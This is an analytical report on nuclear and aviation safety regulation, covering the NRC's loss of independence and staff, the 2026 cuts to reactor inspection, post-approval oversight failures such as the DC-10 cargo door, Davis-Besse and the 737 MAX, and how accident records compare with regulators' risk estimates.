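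The NRC lost more than 10% of its staff in the first year of Trump's second term, according to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026). About a third of those who left took government buyouts, and the rest resigned or were dismissed. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs in 2027. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

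The AEC's experience in the 1960s suggests what may happen if applications increase as the government hopes. Its licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by only half, so each employee had about four times as much work. The average time to get a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The delays frustrated utilities but gave the staff time to finish their reviews. Under a fixed deadline, an overloaded agency has to become more efficient, reject incomplete applications or check less.

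Better applications and standard designs could make up some of the difference. If the NRC has already approved a reactor, its engineers shouldn't need to analyse an identical one from scratch. But for a completely new design, the NRC may find it hard to replace a lost specialist in sodium coolant within 18 months.

### The White House and the commissioners

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. If the NRC and the reviewers disagree, the president decides. The NRC doesn't publish a draft until both sides have agreed on it, so outsiders can't see what the White House changed. The review can also delay rules. NRC commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, but it was still under review in February 2026.

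On 13 June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner who had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. Hanson called the dismissal illegal. A year later the Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win when it ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of multimember agencies without cause (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but in her dissent Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed the NRC among the bodies likely to lose their independence.

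Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who can be dismissed are accountable to the president, and through him to voters. This is a serious argument when applied to rules, which involve value judgements such as how much the public should pay to avoid a small risk. An overly cautious regulator can do a lot of harm, and voters should have some way to correct it. The argument is much weaker for technical findings, such as whether a valve will stick, because voters have no view on them. A commissioner who can lose her job over any decision has a reason to go along with the president on technical findings as well as rules.

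Three officials at the NRC or elsewhere in the federal government told Camacho anonymously that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy, and sometimes at their direction. Energy officials also sit on a steering board that oversees the NRC's reforms. But two officials at the Department of Energy said that the government-efficiency representative placed inside the NRC had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific item. None of these people is a neutral witness, and readers can't assess the anonymous ones. The dismissal and the review of rules are on the public record, so they are firmer evidence that the NRC has become less independent, though they don't show that it has approved anything unsafe.

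### Approvals through the Energy and Defense departments

A company can now build a test reactor for research or demonstration without an NRC licence if the Department of Energy authorises it. Commercial reactors still need the NRC's approval. The developer submits a preliminary safety analysis and then a final one. After approving both, the department checks whether the plant and its staff are ready, and then authorises start-up.

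In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects for its Reactor Pilot Program, which aimed for at least three reactors to achieve a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Aalo Atomics' test reactor was the fourth to do so, in what the Department of Energy (2026) calls a "zero-power" demonstration. Oklo's test reactor in Texas followed in August, less than a year after the company broke ground. The Defense Department has its own programme, in which the Army has awarded five companies up to $2.2 billion for small reactors at military bases.

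These are impressive feats of engineering and construction. But a reactor at almost no power produces almost no heat, so reaching this stage provides very little evidence about whether it would stay cool if a pipe broke at full power. Running it longer at higher power would provide better evidence, though still not about very rare accidents.

The NRC's October rule lets a developer use such an authorisation when applying for a commercial licence. Executive Order 14300 called for the NRC to review only new risks, not those the other departments had already addressed. The rule is more cautious, since the NRC says applicants must show how the earlier authorisation satisfies its regulations and explain any differences in the design, site or hazards. FedScoop reports that the agency also promised to continue its independent reviews, and added a subsection after critics warned that standards might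 fall.

An NRC engineer is therefore still free to disagree with the Department of Energy, but that may be hard if her deadline is close and the department's officials are helping to run her agency's reforms. In September 2025 the NRC's former chairman David Wright told senators that one of those officials had talked in a meeting about the NRC "rubber-stamping" other departments' approvals, and that he had objected. Another person who knew about the meeting said the official had only proposed that both agencies review designs at the same time.

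Simultaneous review would be a sensible way to save time. Under guidance that the NRC released in January 2026, its staff can watch the other departments' reviews, ask questions and comment, which should help them learn about a design early. But the Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power, so relying on its conclusions would partly undo the split of 1974. The department may also apply different standards. In January 2026 it dropped its rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", while the NRC was still reconsidering its own version.

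### The case for faster licensing

Reformers point out that since 1978 only two American reactors have both begun construction and entered commercial operation. Reviews and construction also became slower. The first reactor at Beaver Valley, in Pennsylvania, got its operating licence six years after its construction permit, while the second took 13 years. The Three Mile Island accident happened between the two operating licences, so some of the extra time went on changes that may well have been justified.

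The White House also argues that the NRC has tried to protect Americans from remote risks while ignoring the risks of other kinds of energy. Suppose a new reactor would replace a coal plant whose smoke kills 30 people a year. If the review took two years longer, the smoke would kill 60 more people. If the additional work reduced the chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people by one in 1,000, it would save one life on average, far fewer than were lost to the delay.

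However, this assumes that the company would have built the reactor two years earlier. Under its 1989 licensing framework, the NRC approved eight of 20 applications, but only the two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, are operating. Companies suspended or abandoned the other approved projects for cost or other reasons. The NRC had also increased its staff by about a third to prepare for the expected nuclear revival of the 2000s. Then shale gas made electricity cheap, a recession reduced demand, and builders struggled to find suppliers and skilled workers.

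This suggests that slow licensing was not the main obstacle in those years. Licensing may still have done harm, because regulation can also raise construction costs, and the figures leave out companies that never applied. The situation may also be different now, since demand for electricity is growing and investors have put record sums into nuclear companies.

The reformers can also point to results from the year after the order, when the NRC issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming, and finished one licence renewal in under 12 months, a record (NRC (2026)). Judi Greenwald, who runs a think tank that supports advanced reactors, says the agency was already getting faster before the changes, which would mean the order deserves only part of the credit.

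### The case against the changes

Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, thinks an agency can't be independent if the White House and other departments tell it how to do its job, and that this affects public safety. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists describes the changes as an experiment to test whether regulation was really what held nuclear power back. Both have criticised the industry or its regulation for years, but some people who want more reactors are also concerned.

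Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation promotes energy innovation, support several of the reforms, including a narrower role for the advisory committee, but warn of "a real risk of overcorrection". Repeated reorganisation can slow an agency down, because staff and applicants have to learn new procedures just as the applications arrive. A loss of public confidence could also hurt the industry far more than a few months' delay. After the Fukushima accident, American regulators spent a great deal of time on safety upgrades, even though it happened in Japan.

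The critics' strongest evidence is that several changes all make careful review harder. The NRC could probably cope with a strict deadline if it had plenty of experienced staff, or with fewer staff if it could take longer. Meeting a strict deadline with fewer staff, while also writing 33 rules and worrying about dismissal, is much harder. The critics have not yet identified a reactor that the NRC wrongly approved, but it would be early to expect one.

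### Telling a faster review from a weaker one

The length of a review is poor evidence of its quality. Suppose the NRC used to take 36 months to review a reactor, with 18 months of technical work, 12 months of waiting for the company's answers and then a six-month hearing. If the company submits a complete application and the hearing runs alongside the review, the NRC can finish in 18 months without cutting any technical work. If the hearing runs alongside the review but the company still takes 12 months to answer, the NRC can meet an 18-month deadline by cutting the technical work to six months. Both reviews take 18 months, so to tell them apart an outsider needs to know how many hours the engineers spent on the hard questions.

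A few years without an accident would not show that the reviews were strong enough either. If 20 new reactors ran for five years at the NRC's benchmark rate for core damage, the chance of core damage would be about 1%. If weak reviews made the reactors ten times more dangerous, there would still be about a 90% chance of no core damage in that time.

The NRC could provide better evidence by publishing how many serious questions its staff asked about each design and how often the company changed something as a result. These numbers might fall because applications had improved, so the agency should also ask an outside team that gains nothing from approval to check some completed reviews. If the team finds that the NRC missed a larger number of serious errors than in older reviews, the process has become weaker.

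Reactors reviewed by two regulators offer another test. Last Energy's test reactor in Texas has the same core as its commercial design, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026). The company is also seeking approval for four commercial units in South Wales. If British inspectors find a serious flaw in the core that the Department of Energy accepted, the NRC should be slower to rely on the department's conclusions. Some differences in the findings would be expected because the two reactors are not identical.

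It would also help to know why engineers leave the NRC and what happens when an engineer there formally disagrees with a decision. The most informative case may be the first application that still has an important gap after 18 months. If the NRC refuses the application or takes longer to decide, and its commissioners keep their jobs, that would be good evidence that the agency can still withhold approval.

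## Keeping the approval true in service

A regulator must be able to change its mind about a design it has already accepted, as well as refuse a bad one. An airliner may fly for 30 years and a reactor may run for 60, so engineers learn much of what they know about a design after it is approved. Factories also make mistakes, parts corrode, and operators use equipment in ways its designers didn't expect. Somebody therefore has to keep checking that each aircraft or plant matches the approved design, and that the design is still good enough.

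### How regulators follow a product after approval

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft and thinks others of the same design probably have it or will develop it. The directive is a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict all of them, and nobody may fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. Airlines often get months or years to do the work, though the FAA can demand it before the next flight. Manufacturers also send airlines service bulletins, which may describe the same repair, but an airline can usually decline it unless the regulator makes it compulsory.

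The holder of a production certificate must run a quality system that ensures each aircraft matches the approved design. FAA inspectors audit the system and examine samples of the work. They can't watch every mechanic, so they depend heavily on records of who removed or installed a part and who checked it.

American nuclear regulation relies on frequent inspection. Britain also inspects its plants, but it requires operators to carry out a periodic safety review every ten years or so. The operator compares the whole plant with current standards, looks at how it has aged and what has gone wrong at similar plants, and makes any improvements that are reasonably practicable. The United States has no direct equivalent. The NRC can order changes to an existing plant, but unless they are needed for adequate protection of the public, it generally has to show that they would make the plant substantially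 safer and are worth the cost.

Inspections and periodic reviews catch different problems. Suppose a plant has a sea wall 5 m high, and geologists now think the sea could reach 7 m. An inspector could visit every week and truthfully report that the wall is in perfect condition. The operator would find the problem only in a review that reconsidered why it had chosen 5 m. But a review every ten years is too slow for some problems. TEPCO's estimate of the tsunami at Fukushima nearly tripled in six years, and steel can corrode faster than that.

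### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above broke part of the floor, damaging the control cables that ran to the tail. The captain still had enough control to land at Detroit, and everybody survived.

Investigators soon traced the failure to the door's outside handle, which a baggage handler could force shut when the latches weren't fully closed, making the door look locked. The NTSB recommended a lock that would make this physically impossible, and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor if a door did open. Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor that built the fuselage, warned his managers that more doors would inevitably open in flight and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. The managers didn't pass his warning on,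 partly because they worried about who would pay for the changes.

The FAA could have issued an airworthiness directive, which would have grounded some aircraft and embarrassed the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, while it was competing with Lockheed for orders. Instead, the head of the FAA agreed with the president of the company's Douglas division that the company would fix the door through service bulletins. The changes included a small window for checking the lock pins and a plate that made the handle much harder to force.

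On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door soon after leaving Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people aboard died. The aircraft had the window but not the plate, although factory records listed the plate as fitted.

A directive might not have saved this aircraft, because an inspector who trusted the records would have concluded that it complied. The FAA's worse mistake was to accept a repair that still depended partly on someone checking through a window. The Windsor accident had already shown what could happen when a handler wrongly thought the door was locked, and the NTSB had proposed a lock that did not depend on the handler's judgment.

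### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In early 2001, inspectors at a plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in some of the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If one broke off, cooling water would pour out of the hole. That August the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year.

FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down to refuel at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut it down earlier. An early shutdown would have cost the company several weeks of electricity sales, and the NRC had no proof that this reactor was cracked. The two sides agreed to a shutdown on 16 February, about seven weeks after the original deadline. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the staff had been influenced largely by a wish to reduce the cost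 to FirstEnergy.

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity in the reactor lid beside it. Leaking cooling water, which contains boric acid, had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the water. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown at about six in 1,000, or 60 times its benchmark.

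The NRC had been deciding how long to tolerate possible cracks, but the plant turned out to have a different and worse problem. Even with a perfect estimate of the risk from cracks, NRC staff could have underestimated the value of inspecting the plant. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections. An operator that wants permission to delay an inspection has a reason to describe its equipment optimistically, so a regulator should be especially reluctant to take its word about the condition of a part that nobody has recently examined.

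### The risk estimate after Lion Air

The Boeing 737 MAX had been carrying passengers for 17 months when Lion Air flight 610 crashed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Within days the FAA knew that a false sensor reading could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond. In early December, FAA engineers estimated that if Boeing left MCAS unchanged, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life, assuming that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and recover.

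Boeing was already working on new software, so the FAA had to decide whether to ground the aircraft until the software was ready. The risk looks much smaller when spread over time, even though fifteen crashes sounds like an overwhelming reason to ground the aircraft. Suppose the fleet would fly for 45 years and average 3,000 aircraft, and that 300 were flying when the FAA made its decision.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
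|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet in an average year | 15 ÷ 45 | One crash every three years |
| The 300 aircraft already flying | 0.33 × 300/3,000 | One crash every 30 years |
| A six-month wait for new software | 0.033 × 0.5 | A 1-in-60 chance of a crash |

Grounding the fleet, by contrast, was certain to cost airlines and Boeing a great deal of money. Officials understandably found a few months' wait tolerable, especially since the directive had given pilots information the Lion Air crew had lacked.

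But 1 in 60 was still far too high by the FAA's standards for new designs. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, it would equal one crash in 27 million flight hours, or 37 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The figure also depended on almost every crew recovering. When the FAA made its estimate, two Lion Air crews had faced the fault, and one had crashed. The chance of a crash during the wait would be about 15% if one crew in ten failed to recover, and about 57% if half did.

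The only real examples anyone had were two flights, and they did not support a figure of one in 100. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate, though, and neither crew had seen the directive. The engineers were again relying on an assumption about pilots, after an accident had shown how poor Boeing's earlier one was.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying until three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, by which time regulators in many other countries had grounded it. The House committee calls the FAA's risk analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety". The phrase is a little unfair to the method, since any regulator that doesn't ground every aircraft with a known fault has to estimate how long it can wait. The FAA could also have chosen a measure between grounding and a written warning, such as making every crew practise the whole failure in a simulator, with all the false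 alarms, before flying the MAX again. If many crews had failed, the FAA would have had a much better reason to ground the aircraft before the second crash.

### The missing bolts on Alaska Airlines flight 1282

The FAA's decision after Lion Air concerned a flaw in the design, but an accident on 5 January 2024 happened because an almost new 737 MAX 9 did not match its design. As the aircraft climbed out of Portland, Oregon, a door plug came off the side of the cabin at roughly 14,800 feet. A door plug is a door-sized panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, and seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries.

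The approved design used four bolts to stop the door plug from sliding upwards and coming free. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains how the aircraft left the factory without them. Boeing workers had to open the plug so that others could repair rivets beside it. Under Boeing's procedure, they should have created a removal record, which would have listed the work needed to restore the plug and required an inspector to check it, but nobody did. Workers then closed the plug without its bolts, and no inspector examined it. During later flights the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch, too little for the pilots to notice in a routine pre-flight inspection.

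The inspection depended on the record, because Boeing's inspectors used the record to learn that there was something to inspect. One omission therefore disabled both safeguards. None of the workers on duty when the plug was opened or closed had experience with the task, which made the omission more likely.

Boeing and the FAA had known for at least ten years that workers often failed to follow the procedure for removing parts. Rewriting the procedure clearly and training workers to use it would have cost far less than grounding a fleet. Boeing made several corrections, which the FAA accepted, but the problem continued. The NTSB blamed the FAA's audits and record-keeping for the agency's failure to recognise that the problem was recurring. It recommended that the FAA keep relevant records for more than five years and give its inspectors access to them. An inspector who sees only the latest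 violation will reasonably ask Boeing to correct it, and won't know to ask why previous corrections failed.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported. That is a fair judgement of the procedure, though nobody could have predicted from past violations that the next mistake would involve this plug.

The FAA acted much faster after this accident than it had after Lion Air, grounding about 170 similar aircraft the next day. The decision was also easier because mechanics could check for the bolts by opening a wall panel, which let airlines return sound aircraft to service within weeks. The NTSB also asked Boeing to finish certifying an improved door plug and offer it for aircraft already in service, and asked the FAA to require the change.

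### The 2026 cuts to reactor inspection

On 25 March 2026 the NRC approved the largest changes to its inspection of operating reactors since the current system began in 2000. Under this system, the NRC has at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant and sends specialists from its regional offices. Inspectors grade findings by colour. Most are green, meaning very low safety significance. A plant with more serious findings gets more inspection.

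In February, the agency's staff put the routine inspection of a typical two-reactor site at 2,012 hours a year and proposed cutting inspection hours by 38% (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). The commissioners accepted most of the proposal but changed two important parts.

| Inspection | Before | Staff proposal | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
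| Engineering | 280 hours a year on average | 175 hours every year | 175 hours every three years |
| Team review of how the plant finds and corrects its own problems | Four inspectors every two years | No routine team review | Two inspectors every three years |

Obadina and Siwy calculate in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that the first change reduces engineering inspection to about 58 hours a year. Restoring the team review adds back about 35 hours. The total cut may therefore be a few percentage points larger than the staff proposed, although the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* still gives it as 38%.

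The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a minor problem as a finding, though plants must still correct problems that fall below it. Security inspection will fall by about half, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). After the current three-year cycle, plants will run their own mock attacks while the NRC watches. Edwin Lyman compared these future exercises to professional wrestling in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*.

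#### The reasons for cutting

Congress and President Trump had told the NRC to make inspection more efficient, as part of a wider overhaul of nuclear regulation. The staff also had evidence that the plants had improved. Over 25 years, the yearly number of events that brought a reactor measurably closer to core damage fell by about 60%. Sudden shutdowns have been roughly half as frequent since 2020 as in the system's first five years. Findings more serious than green have been about 70% less common since 2015 than before. Meanwhile, King notes, inspection hours had fallen by only 7%.

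Some inspections also found very little. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an internal video in which Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told staff that the agency spent a lot of time on security, radiation protection and emergency planning, where operators already had good practices. The NRC is right that inspection burdens operators, since engineers can't work on the plant while they are finding documents for an inspector.

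Sudden shutdowns are more reliable evidence than inspection findings because a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is present. King reports that green findings reached their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. Inspectors presumably found fewer problems that year because they were looking less, not because the plants had briefly become much safer.

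#### The objections

All the commissioners whose votes are described here approved the package, but two had serious reservations. Crowell wrote in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that an annual engineering inspection was essential, and that the NRC should study the effects of the new version before making it less frequent. He lost that argument to the chairman, Ho Nieh, who thought inspectors could examine engineering work during other inspections. Crowell also considered the 7% figure misleading, because inspection had peaked at nearly 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012 and had already fallen by about 16% since then. The drop weakens the claim that the NRC had failed to adjust, but it also gives the reformers some support, since serious findings became less common over the same period.

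Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, argued against judging engineering inspections by how many serious findings they produce. Inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, and most of their findings are minor because they catch problems early. An emergency pump with a poor maintenance plan, for example, may cause no trouble for years, then fail when the plant needs it. He also feared that several cuts at once could turn a system that prevents problems into one that reacts to them.

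The longer interval matters most for flaws like that one. If a flaw can start at any time and an inspection always finds it, it will go unnoticed for an average of six months with yearly inspections and 18 months with inspections every three years. Inspectors examine only a sample of the equipment, so both figures are too low. Resident inspectors will catch some flaws sooner, but they may lack the specialist's knowledge, and the NRC is asking them to take on more subjects.

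Davis-Besse shows the danger of relying on a plant's general record. The NRC had regarded it as a good performer, and boric acid ate through its reactor lid without causing a sudden shutdown. In 2026 the NRC staff proposed, as one of several smaller changes, spending fewer hours on reviews of boric acid corrosion. That may be reasonable, since many plants have replaced their lids and operators now know what to look for. But a low number of recent findings would be a poor reason on its own, because operators may be preventing corrosion partly in expectation of inspections.

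Some of the other changes could improve safety. Morgan Lewis reports that a plant that discovers a white problem (the grade above green) will no longer face a higher level of oversight for it, although inspectors will still follow it up. This gives operators a reason to look harder and report what they find. However, several white findings at one plant will no longer add up to a higher level of oversight, even though several modest problems can be the first sign that a plant is badly run.

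The cuts also coincide with a loss of NRC staff. In May, Crowell said the agency had lost 510 employees over 16 months and hired only 59 (Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026)). The commissioners want to train regional inspectors to work on licensing as the agency's priorities change. In his vote, Crowell pointed out that investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing new plants and giving too little attention to those already running.

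#### How the NRC will judge the result

NRC staff must review the new engineering inspection after 24 months and later assess the combined effect of all the changes (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They can restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly. But if the NRC spreads three-yearly inspections evenly, about a third of plants will not have had one by the 24-month review.

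The agency will also have weaker evidence. It will make fewer inspections and record fewer of the minor problems it finds, so findings will probably fall even if the plants get worse. A better test would be to keep inspecting a few randomly chosen plants as thoroughly as before. If inspectors found many more important problems there than at other plants, the NRC would know that the reduced inspections were missing important problems.

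### When to reopen an approval

Regulators should decide in advance what evidence will reopen an approval, because during a crisis they can easily see the disruption that stopping would cause but are unsure how dangerous it is to continue. When an approval is reopened, a named official should set a deadline for showing that continued operation is safe, decide what restrictions apply until then, and stop operation if nobody can show this in time. Reopening an approval doesn't always require grounding a fleet or shutting down a reactor.

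| Trigger | What to examine |
|---|---|
| A failure happens much sooner or more often than predicted | The original calculation, before anyone uses it to decide how long to wait |
| Skill or luck narrowly prevents a disaster | What would happen with an average crew on a bad day |
| A similar aircraft or plant develops a defect | The actual part in every other unit, including for defects nobody was looking for |
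| One unit doesn't match the approved design | Other units from the same factory, and the records as well as the parts |
| The same violation returns after a correction | Why the earlier correction failed |
| A new estimate puts a hazard beyond the design basis | Cheap protection that the operator could add while experts argue |
| An operator changes the equipment, its use or its maintenance | Every assumption in the approval that the change affects |
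| Somebody cuts an inspection | Which problems it used to catch, and who would catch them now |

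## Comparing approvals with the accident record

If approval works, airliners and reactors should be about as safe as regulators judged them to be. Airliners as a group have been much safer than that, although the 737 MAX was far more dangerous until regulators grounded it. Reactors have melted down somewhat more often than the American benchmark, but there have been so few meltdowns that this result depends on how we count them.

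### The fall in airliner accidents

Large jets had 31 fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Boeing's figures imply about 285 million departures in that time, or roughly nine million per fatal accident. The fatal accident rate was 60% lower than in the previous ten years.

The rate for a single year depends much more on what the compiler includes. The first row below is from Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), and the last is from IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association.

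| What the 2025 count includes | Fatal accidents | Rate per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Large jets | 3 | 0.09 |
| Large jets, with Air India flight 171 added | 4 | 0.11 |
| Jets and turboprops | 8 | 0.21 |

Flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad in June 2025 and killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. Airbus and Boeing both leave the crash out of their accident figures until investigators settle the cause. The rule is consistent, but it means that both manufacturers' 2025 figures omit the year's deadliest accident. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) evidently covers more aircraft than the manufacturers' figures do, since it counts an average of 11.8 fatal airliner accidents a year from 2020 to 2024.

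Most fatal accidents don't begin with a broken aircraft, so none of these rates directly tests certification. The fairest comparison is with the assumption behind the one-in-a-billion limit, that system failures would cause no more than one serious accident in 10 million flight hours. Boeing's regional tables attribute five of the 31 fatal accidents to failures of engines or other systems. The jets flew about 650 million hours over the decade, so one such accident occurred about every 130 million hours.

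The true rate is probably a little worse. Boeing's tables list no system failures among the fatal accidents of Asian and Pacific airlines, so Boeing must have classified the Lion Air crash under another heading. Adding that crash and Air India's, which followed a loss of engine thrust, raises the rate to one in about 93 million hours. The count also leaves out serious accidents that killed nobody. Even so, airliners would still have beaten the target by a wide margin.

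### The 737 MAX before its grounding

An average for all airliners can hide one bad design. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019) lists eight fatal hull losses (crashes that destroyed the aircraft and killed someone) for the previous 737 generation by the end of 2018, or 0.08 per million flights. AirSafe.com's figure for 2019, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *737 Model in China Crash Has Strong Safety Record, Isn’t the Max*, was 0.07.

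The MAX's rate is harder to calculate because sources disagree about how often it had flown. Boeing's rate for the end of 2018, when only the Lion Air aircraft had crashed, implies 204,000 flights. The rate in AirlineRatings' *How safe is the Boeing 737?* implies 277,000 by the grounding in March 2019, while KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported 650,000.

| Period | Crashes | Flights | Crashes per million flights | Multiple of the previous 737's rate |
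|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2018 | 1 | 204,000 | 4.9 | 61 |
| To the grounding, low flight count | 2 | 277,000 | 7.2 | 90 |
| To the grounding, high flight count | 2 | 650,000 | 3.1 | 38 |

Two crashes are also too few to establish a rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the average number of crashes expected over the same flights runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Allowing for both flight counts, the MAX's underlying rate could have been from 0.4 to 26 crashes per million flights. Even the low end of that range is nearly five times the previous generation's rate.

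If the MAX had been as safe as its predecessor, the chance of two or more crashes in 650,000 flights would have been about one in 770. This figure overstates the case against bad luck, because people calculated it only after the MAX had crashed. Boeing's table lists more than 30 types of jet, and the chance that at least one would start this badly by luck is closer to one in 20. The best evidence against bad luck is that investigators traced both crashes to the same flaw.

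Boeing's 2026 figures imply that the MAX had made about 7.4 million flights by the end of 2025, with two fatal hull losses. Its overall rate is 0.27 per million, but this averages the original and redesigned aircraft, so it isn't accurate for either. The redesigned MAX has made about seven million flights without a fatal hull loss. That is encouraging, but it would need about 37 million such flights to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as its predecessor.

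### Counting damaged reactors

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. More than 400 reactors have run worldwide since then, bringing the total to roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with no other known meltdown.

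| What we count | Events | Rate with 15,000 reactor-years | Rate with 20,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three accidents, Fukushima once | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| All three accidents, Fukushima three times | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Without Chernobyl, Fukushima once | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Without Chernobyl, Fukushima three times | 4 | 1 in 3,750 | 1 in 5,000 |

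One tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they should count as one event when estimating how often to expect a nuclear disaster, but as three when estimating the average risk to a single reactor.

Leaving out Chernobyl makes sense for judging American or British approvals, since neither country's regulator had accepted that Soviet design. The operating years of other reactors of the same design should then come out too, which would raise the figures in the last two rows slightly. But almost every bad accident has some special feature, and anyone who keeps excluding accidents for such reasons will underestimate the risk. The count also depends on the definition of core damage. If any melted fuel counts, Fermi 1, which melted two fuel assemblies near Detroit, would add one accident to every row.

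At the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000, we would expect about two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. The chance of at least three would be about one in three, so the record is compatible with the benchmark. If operators had calculated an average of one in 50,000, the expected number would be 0.4, and the chance of three or more would be under 1%. The record is therefore decent evidence against very optimistic calculations for the reactors that have already run. It provides almost no evidence about Westinghouse's figure of one in 2.4 million for the AP1000, because so few AP1000s exist.

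Some researchers draw a stronger conclusion. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that earlier studies almost universally found calculated risks to be dramatically too low. The 2012 paper puts the error at about a factor of 100 for nuclear accidents that cost more than $1 billion. Selecting accidents by cost gives researchers more cases to study, but an accident can be very expensive without melting any fuel. That estimate therefore doesn't show that core damage is 100 times more common than calculated.

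Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that the method can't account for dependence between the event that starts an accident and the plant's protection against it, as when a tsunami causes an emergency and floods the emergency generators. If so, the calculations might be too low. The main reply is that operators improved their plants after each accident, so the historical rate may overstate today's risk. Both points are plausible, and three accidents are too few to determine which effect is larger.

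Deaths per unit of electricity are a separate measure of harm. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-4,000 chance of core damage each year, and such an accident would kill 1,000 people on average. The reactor would then cause an average of one death every four years. A coal plant that produces the same electricity and whose smoke kills 30 people a year would be 120 times as deadly. A reactor can be much less safe than its approval implied and still cause fewer deaths than a coal plant. But this measure leaves out evacuations and abandoned land, and for Chernobyl it depends heavily on disputed estimates of how many cancers small doses of radiation cause.

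### Learning from service

No test could have shown in advance that airliners would be as reliable as they are. John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, thinks the industry learned to make them this reliable over decades, by investigating crashes and close calls to find what engineers' calculations had missed. His article *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* argues that each tenfold improvement in reliability requires engineers to anticipate events ten times rarer, and that tests and models never reproduce the world well enough for that.

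Learning from faults in service depends on designs changing slowly, because a lesson from an old aircraft may not apply to a very different new one. It also requires airlines to fly enough for rare faults to appear, and companies to pay for investigations and accept blame. Downer doubts that regulators can fully enforce these habits. For example, they can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but someone still has to judge whether an aircraft is a new design or a light modification.

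Pilots also report mistakes that harmed nobody. In 1976 the FAA set up an anonymous system for these reports, run by an independent unit at NASA. The system gives pilots immunity for a mistake and now receives thousands of reports a month, according to LSE Business Review's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018).

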